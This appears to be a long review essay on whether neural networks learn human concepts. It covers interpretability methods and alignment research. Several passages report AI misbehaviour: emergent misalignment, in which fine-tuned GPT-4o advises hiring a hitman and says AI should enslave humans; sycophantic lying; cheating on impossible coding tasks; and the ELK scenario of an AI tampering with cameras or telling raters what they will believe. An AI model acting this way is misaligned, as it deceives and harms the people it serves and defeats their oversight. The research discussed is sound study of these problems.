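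People's judgments of similarity also change with context. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A standard model chooses the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe, because the dog and the horse are animals. Born and colleagues adjusted the networks' similarity scores to account for the extra picture, and the networks' predictions of human choices improved by up to 15%. A network that represents each object as a fixed point, with one fixed measure of distance, will miss such shifts even if it matches people well on average.

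Concepts also help people learn new things. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had people deliver gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes. Each gift was a new photograph, and participants had to learn from feedback what each dinosaur liked, such as metallic things. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the representations of 86 neural networks, using the same sequence of examples, and used the classifiers to predict people's choices.

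Versions of CLIP made the best predictions. Some even predicted people's choices better than the dimension the researchers had used to define the dinosaurs' tastes. Larger networks also did better, unlike in the 2023 study of similarity judgments. Demircan and colleagues then tried three sets of representations other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like, one of them using an earlier method of Muttenthaler's. These did not consistently improve the predictions, so making a network more human-like on one kind of task does not guarantee that it will generalise from new examples as people do.

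## Whether human concepts can be found inside a network

Two learners can sort objects the same way for different reasons, so researchers also use interpretability tools to look for concepts in a network's activations. But the researchers choose which concepts to look for, or name what they find, so they can attribute a human concept to a network that does not have it.

### Single units

The simplest approach is to examine a single unit. In activation maximisation, researchers adjust an image until it activates one unit as strongly as possible, then judge from the image what the unit represents. Freiesleben describes a unit for which three slightly different runs produced what look like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He warns that people are biased towards seeing human concepts in such images and probably can't recognise any other kind.

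Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this judgment with a measurement. People outline concepts such as "airplane" in a collection of pictures, and a program marks the areas where a unit is most active. The score is

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either),

which stands for "intersection over union". Suppose the outlined airplanes cover 100 pixels, the unit's active area also covers 100, and the two share 8. The score is 8/192, or 0.042. That would be enough to count the unit as an airplane detector, because the threshold was 0.04.

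Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues did not justify this threshold, and that even their best examples reach only 0.30. In ResNet, the most interpretable network by their measure, only a small fraction of units passed. About a quarter of the concepts matched at least one unit, while "airplane" matched up to 37 units. The matches were not pure chance, since they weakened when Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space, which mixed the units together.

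In a follow-up study, removing matched units had little effect on the network's overall accuracy. Accuracy on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. These units therefore only loosely pass Freiesleben's activity test and mostly do badly on his removal test. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would also do little harm, but this is a guess. If the units can compensate for one another, removing them all could do much more damage than removing one.

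### Concept vectors

A concept that is spread over many units may still have its own direction in the space of activations. Been Kim and colleagues look for such directions with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV):

- Researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as the colour red, and pictures that do not.
- They run the pictures through the network, store one layer's activations, and train a linear probe to separate the two groups. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them.
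- They take other pictures, say of fire engines, and shift the activations a by a small amount ε along v. The effect on the network's score h for "fire engine" is

[h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε.

Kim and colleagues found that more red increased an ImageNet classifier's confidence that an image showed a fire engine. They also found that another network associated aprons with women.

These results are evidence that networks learn some human concepts, and the last step tests whether a network uses a concept as well as whether it contains it. But the vector depends on the examples used to find it. As Freiesleben points out, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. Also, if a layer has more dimensions than there are pictures, a linear probe can nearly always separate two groups of pictures, even if the groups are random.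 A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a concept unless the probe also works on new pictures.

TCAV and probes trained on human labels cannot find a network's non-human concepts, because they test only for concepts that people supply. Even a match may be misleading, just as someone searching a Finnish newspaper for English words would find "on", "me" and "he", which are Finnish words with other meanings.

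### More features than dimensions

Researchers would rather find a network's features first and name them afterwards. According to the superposition hypothesis, finding them is hard because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions.

A layer with two units has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero, which removes the two errors. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions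 has a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere much less.

Researchers studying disentanglement assumed that there were no more factors than dimensions. The β-VAE had ten dimensions for five factors, and every picture had a value for each factor, such as size or position. Superposition works well for properties that are usually absent, such as a sentence being about bridges or written in Finnish. If a layer stores such properties in superposition, a search for one unit per concept will fail even if every feature is a familiar human concept.

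### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations x and computes a strength for each feature i in a large dictionary:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i).

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i.

Training adjusts the weights w_i, the constants b_i and b, and the directions to minimise

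L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The penalty helps to choose between sets of directions. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for French and for computer code, which rarely occur together. With these two directions in the dictionary, a French sentence needs one feature at strength 1, so the penalty is 1 (before multiplying by λ). Two directions at 45 degrees to the originals could rebuild the same sentence, but each would need a strength of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours separate features for French and code. The penalty would not help with the apples, because every apple has both a size and a hue, and the average penalty would be the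 same for their mixtures u and v.

### Features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the method was not simply rediscovering neurons.

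One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another feature responded to a line of Python in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues concluded that this feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

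Changing the feature's value changed what the model wrote. Setting it to three times its usual maximum on a correct program made the model produce an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault. In a similar test, strengthening a feature for addition while the model was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3.

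The coding error feature is much better evidence than a picture that excites a unit, because it responds to many kinds of coding error and changing it changes the model's output in the way its name suggests. But Templeton and colleagues pushed the features well outside their normal range, which shows what a feature can do rather than how much the model usually depends on it. They also chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and suspect that many other features represent errors in code.

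The dictionaries were also incomplete. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace one layer's activations with a good autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert a drop in performance into computing power accurately. If a network has concepts that don't fit the autoencoder's assumptions, some of them may be in the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct.

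### Different dictionaries for the same activations

If an autoencoder discovers a network's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

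One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, so the unshared features were not all noise. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Even with nine dictionaries, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

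In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a typical autoencoder's features reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

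The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model, used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions. Their most useful result is that the unstable features, though different from run to run, together covered much the same region of the space. Different dictionaries put different axes through that region, much as the apple pictures could be described either by size and hue or by the mixtures u and v. A concept that appears in nearly every dictionary is therefore a better candidate for something in the network than one that appears in a single dictionary.

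Stability would not settle the matter, though, because all the dictionaries could share a bias that comes from the method.

### Missing examples and simple probes

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a bias. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a feature responded to most words that begin with S but not to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the direction for "starts with S", a pattern they call absorption. When they removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

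The sparsity penalty, which separated French from code, also causes this merging. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word with both features, each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can merge the two features for that word with no loss of accuracy.

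Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It is a serious problem for finding human concepts because many of them form hierarchies. Every dog is an animal, so a feature that appears to mean "animal" could fail to activate for dogs, even if the network represents dogs as animals.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. Where a small one has a feature for mathematics, a large one may have separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting less harmful because researchers can still recognise the pieces. But it means the number of concepts researchers find in a network depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The features they find also depend on the length of text analysed. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged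 a model's activations over a whole reply before training an autoencoder. When the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the most active features in a token-by-token dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the averaged dictionary concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A simple linear probe can be better than an autoencoder at detecting a concept chosen in advance. Chanin and colleagues compared the two at identifying a word's first letter, and no autoencoder matched the probes. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the task. But if a probe can find the information along a direction in the network's activations, an autoencoder whose features miss it gives a misleading picture of what the network has learned.

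### Features from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features can look interpretable in a network that has learned nothing. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model describe each feature. To score a description, they gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked which markings fitted the feature.

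In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions had similar scores. In a control version that gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, the scores were close to chance. This difference suggests that an autoencoder can score well on a random network because the network still responds to each token consistently. For example, the autoencoder can find a feature for the token "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

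Most features in random networks responded to only one token or a few, however deep the layer, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high interpretability score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found something real, not that autoencoders find nothing real. Tests that change a feature are more convincing, because a random network can't predict text and so has no sensible behaviour for a feature to control.

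### Curves instead of directions

A dictionary of directions may also be the wrong way to represent some concepts. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill, but when they moved them in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped.

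Language models often represent the months as a loop, which makes sense because December is next to January. An autoencoder can rebuild a loop only by combining many straight directions, each of which fits a small part of it. Goodfire also found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split this curve into 23 features, and none of their labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history", mentions rhyme. The split obscured something close to a human concept that the network had learned.

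### Were the units readable after all?

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on single units too early. He helped find the circuit in InceptionV1, an image network, that first persuaded many of them of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he puts the share at 99–100% in a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data.

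Counting each neuron's two directions of activity separately, he also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and a further 7% have two related ones. In his account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and extended to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

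Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how broadly one job is defined. If he is right, researchers may not need dictionaries, and the problems with seeds and absorption matter less. They would still have to decide what each neuron represents. A neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" has an obvious name, but one that has developed in a way people would not have chosen may not.

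### Names from the strongest examples

To name a neuron or an autoencoder feature, researchers usually start from the inputs that activate it most. For example, Templeton and colleagues illustrated features with passages from the 20 that activated each one most. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, 20 examples cover 0.2% of them.

A feature's weak activations can be quite different from its strongest ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes in a component to use. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activity might express uncertainty, that the autoencoder might separate features badly, or that the label might be slightly wrong. They add that the strongest activations affect the model most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*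 (testingthewaters, 2026) reports some support for this from Goodfire, where removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Loss measures average performance, however, so weak activations could still matter in rare cases.

Strong examples also can't show what a feature misses, such as the animals with low values on VGG-16's animal dimension, or the word "short" for the feature that responds to words beginning with S. Checking whether a feature means "bridge" requires looking at both the things that activate it and the bridges that don't. Templeton and colleagues found the missed cases much harder to measure, because measuring them requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

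A label also has to use words that people understand. If a feature tracks a texture that has no name, and the texture is strongest in pictures of sweaters, the label will probably be "sweater". Having a language model write the labels doesn't solve this, because the model also describes features in human language.

### Translating activity into words

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the aim of interpretability as something like an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons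 is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer issues by reading what the models write. This makes it more urgent to have tools that inspect the activations directly.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It translates activations into text with two modified copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

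‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Text takes the place of the dictionary, so nobody has to name features afterwards.

The translations contain real information. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But the translations also contain false claims. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), such claims do not become rarer with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with several extensions, but found that long training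 can make the translations worse for some kinds of audit.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticize the training objective because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Since the two copies train together, they could in principle come to use "white jacket" as a code for an activation that has nothing to do with clothes. The second copy would then rebuild the activation accurately from text that would mislead a human reader.

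In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to avoid made-up claims by first recovering the text that produced an activation, then having a separate model answer questions about that text. People can check the recovered text, but the method is better suited to showing what the network read than which concepts it used to process that text.

Translation into words is also the tool most likely to make a network look as if it thinks in human concepts, because it expresses every answer in human concepts. The same applies to the J++ lens, a simpler tool from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, which reads out a model's intermediate concepts as tokens from its vocabulary. If a network tracks a pattern like those AlphaZero found in chess, or an exact position on a curve, a translator can leave it out, replace it with the nearest familiar idea, or describe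 it at a length few people would read. A large error in rebuilding the activation means that the text has lost something, but it does not show what is missing, and even a small error does not show that the words have the same meaning in the network as they do for the reader.

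## What a mismatch of concepts means for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and much of it depends on the systems learning human concepts. A company that wants an honest chatbot can't list every honest answer, so it trains the chatbot on examples and hopes the chatbot will apply the same concept of honesty to questions nobody anticipated.

If networks tend to learn human concepts anyway, this might be fairly easy. Wentworth makes that case in *Alignment By Default*, and the argument comes down to four premises:

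- What people want falls under a natural concept. Temperature is a strong candidate for such a concept and fairness a weak one.
- A capable network learns the concept. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without seeing human games, but image classifiers also learned useful patterns that people can't see.
- Training can select the concept, or researchers can find it inside the network. Probes often find concepts that people specify, but two sparse autoencoders can divide up the same activations differently.
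- The network keeps acting on the concept in new situations, and when it searches hard for actions that score well. Classifiers that relied on snow or on invisible patterns failed this test.

Wentworth doesn't think accurate prediction is enough for alignment. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict whatever the person says about right and wrong, but nobody could easily point to the part of it that represents the person's values. Networks can't hold that much detail, so he expects them to rely on summaries. In 2020 he gave a 70% chance that these would include a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would produce a system that acts on it. He put the chance of both at about 10%.

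### Telling the truth or agreeing with the rater

Suppose a chatbot's makers reward it for answers that human raters mark as true. On questions the raters understand well, "say what is true" and "say what the rater will believe" produce the same answers, so the data fit both rules, even though the rules can give different answers on harder questions. An essay in Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks a language model for an important insight. The model predicts what the person is most likely to believe, blames all problems on a group the person dislikes, and gets an enthusiastic response.

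Raters' mistakes can make the problem worse if they follow a pattern. Suppose raters answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong. If the 20 are random typing slips, a model that predicts the truth and one that predicts the raters' beliefs both match 980 answers. But if an optical illusion fooled the raters all 20 times, the model that predicts their beliefs matches all 1,000, and training will favour it. Wentworth hopes for data good enough to lead a network to its existing concept of what people want, but too noisy for it to learn how the raters go wrong. He concedes that such data may not exist.

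In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if a plan is carried out. People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they judge them by the predicted video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the cameras, could look perfect.

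The predictor may have all the information needed to tell that the diamond is gone, since it has to work out what happens in the vault in order to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They consider two reporters that could result from training:

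- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the vault into human terms and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

If people label only cases they understand, and label them correctly, both reporters get every training question right. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it knows in cases people can't check.

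Searching for good plans makes a rare error much more dangerous. Suppose the AI compares a million plans, and 100 of them feed the cameras a recording of the diamond. An ordinary plan might have a 98% chance of producing a video in which the diamond looks safe, while the recording always does. If the AI picks the plan most likely to produce such a video, it will pick one of the 100. A reporter that is right about 99.99% of the plans can therefore be wrong about the one the AI carries out.

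Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour the translator, and found a possible failure for each method they considered. Penalising complicated reporters may not help, because a translator gets more complicated as the predictor does, while a human simulator only has to model a person. Another method was to penalise reporters that can run only after the predictor has finished, since a human simulator seems to need the final video. But if a thief disables the camera first, the predictor may compute that nobody will notice a theft before it computes whether there will be one, so a human simulator could answer before a translator. Others suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose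 among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples only have to be conceivable. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The report even calls it plausible that translating what the predictor has already learned would be the most natural way to answer.

### When the model of the world changes

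The translation is harder the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. In a simple case, a person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor tracks what is at every point in space. The translator only has to find the point with the diamond and look up which human category that point falls in. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which some of the predictor's reasoning has no short explanation in human terms. They call such a difference an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model of the world. If the relevant human concepts are natural latents, a translation exists, though it could still be hard to find.

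The mismatch can also arise after people have specified a goal correctly. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so its goal would no longer determine which states are good. De Blanc considers defining goals by what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same. He rejects this because people care about the room, and an agent whose goal depends only on a sensor signal may manipulate the signal.

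He proposes translating the goal instead. If U₀ is the value of each state in the old model, the value of a state s in the new one is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o), summed over every old state o,

where φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to o. A program chooses φ, and a second map in the other direction, so that each model predicts as nearly as possible what the other does about the results of the agent's actions and what it will see.

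De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one with near certainty, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. Only the old right end had any value, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

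The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If a real diamond and a fake produce the same pictures whatever the agent does, de Blanc's method provides no basis for distinguishing them. He also notes that the method would take too much computation for large models.

### Are moral concepts natural kinds?

Whether a diamond is in a vault is a plain matter of fact. People also want AI systems to be kind and fair, but it is less clear that kindness and fairness correspond to anything a non-human mind would find.

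One argument that they do starts from Wentworth's comparison with trees. A tree has a messy evolutionary history, yet the concept of a tree summarises what we can learn about other trees from one. He thinks the same is true of the concept of a human, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. Boyd saw natural kinds as clusters of properties, and he applied this account to moral goodness too. In his view, human goods such as friendship and cooperation tend to support each other, so they form a cluster that people could discover.

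The opposing argument also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which need not be what is right. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that alignment researchers have to address this challenge under a wide range of views about ethics. If people share a moral concept only because they share ancestors, their agreement is poor evidence that a different kind of mind would arrive at it. Moral concepts such as fairness also vary more from person to person than the concept of a tree does.

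A network could learn what people call cruel even if cruelty isn't a natural kind, just as it could learn the concept of a chair. That would be enough for many purposes, but the network would then have a concept of human opinion, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. The moral counterparts of the two rules for honesty are "do what is right" and "do what the rater will approve of".

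### When bad behaviour spreads

Some evidence suggests that language models do represent a broad distinction between good and bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, did so about 50% of the time.

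Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the apparent intent behind the answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on bad answers. They then strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original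 model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, although the names given to autoencoder features can be misleading.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

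The model seems to represent reckless and cautious speakers differently even before the narrow fine-tuning that misaligns it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model process the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. These differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated domains, including code. Narrow fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing these directions throughout training reduced that figure to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions had no effect.

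That result is weaker than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was no bad behaviour to spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of intent on the model's answers. Models trained on code with an educational purpose gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for models trained on plain insecure code.

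*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds emergent misalignment much more brittle than earlier reports suggested, and attributes part of it to surface properties of the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening those features. They traced the features to web texts about villains and domination. Training on those human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did.

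If the features come from stories about villains, the models have learned something close to a human concept. That doesn't make it a natural kind, because a learner that had never read human fiction might not form it. The concept may also be rather different from moral wrongness. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concern sarcasm, and different kinds of bad training data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour.

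### Does good behaviour spread too?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested the opposite direction at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. On a set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In a related experiment with conversations from many domains, rewarding general helpfulness instead of such traits produced no significant gains, so the conversations alone don't explain the improvement.

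A few examples from one field improved behaviour in others, which is encouraging for alignment by default. This fits the suggestion by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a related argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn broad misalignment because it is an easier solution for the training algorithm than narrow misalignment.

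There is less evidence that good behaviour is a single thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared various OpenAI models' scores on many alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of tests. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. A model that does well on one test may therefore do badly on another.

Behaviour can also depend on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models looked aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt was about coding. They did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. They had apparently learned to behave badly in situations that resembled their training on insecure code.

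When a value and a superficial feature fit the examples equally well, models often follow the feature. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the language was swapped, so that the option avoiding harm was informal and the one promoting justice was formal. They picked the option with the user's apparent value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to go by the value raised this to 33%, and showing them more examples made almost no difference.

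The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, and the user's choices were ambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and none of their validation experiments gave people the same test. The models were also predicting a stranger's preferences from a prompt, and training on the same choices might have a different effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system will infer the concept its designers intended just because that concept fits the data.

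### Does a truth probe still work in a new setting?

If models represent truth in one consistent way, researchers could use a probe to detect that representation instead of relying on the models' output. In several studies, researchers have trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. They often measure success by the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

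Negation alone can produce that extreme failure. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements worked almost perfectly on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes scored close to 0 on statements containing "not". They had probably learned to detect something like whether the things mentioned belong together, which no longer matches truth when a statement is negated. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

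Probes for truth seem to generalize better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carry over to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks because the directions for truth differ between tasks.

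*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of Llama-3.3-70B, reports the most relevant result for honest answers. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, did not work on those five types. The gap was larger in chat models than in models without the later training that turns them into helpful assistants. This training may therefore also separate a model's representation of flattering lies from its representations of other falsehoods.

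A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks a general concept of truth, because a different probe might find it. Even a successful probe can't distinguish "true" from "what an informed person would believe" if the two never differ in its examples.

### Is adequate behaviour enough?

Perhaps AI systems don't need to share our concepts. A sniffer dog responds to certain molecules and knows nothing about terrorism, but its handler can still use it to find bombs. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) doubts that AI systems could share our values in the way a moral agent would, which some think would require something like consciousness. It adds that an autonomous moral agent might arrive at different values anyway. On this view, we should aim for systems that behave acceptably and that we can correct when necessary.

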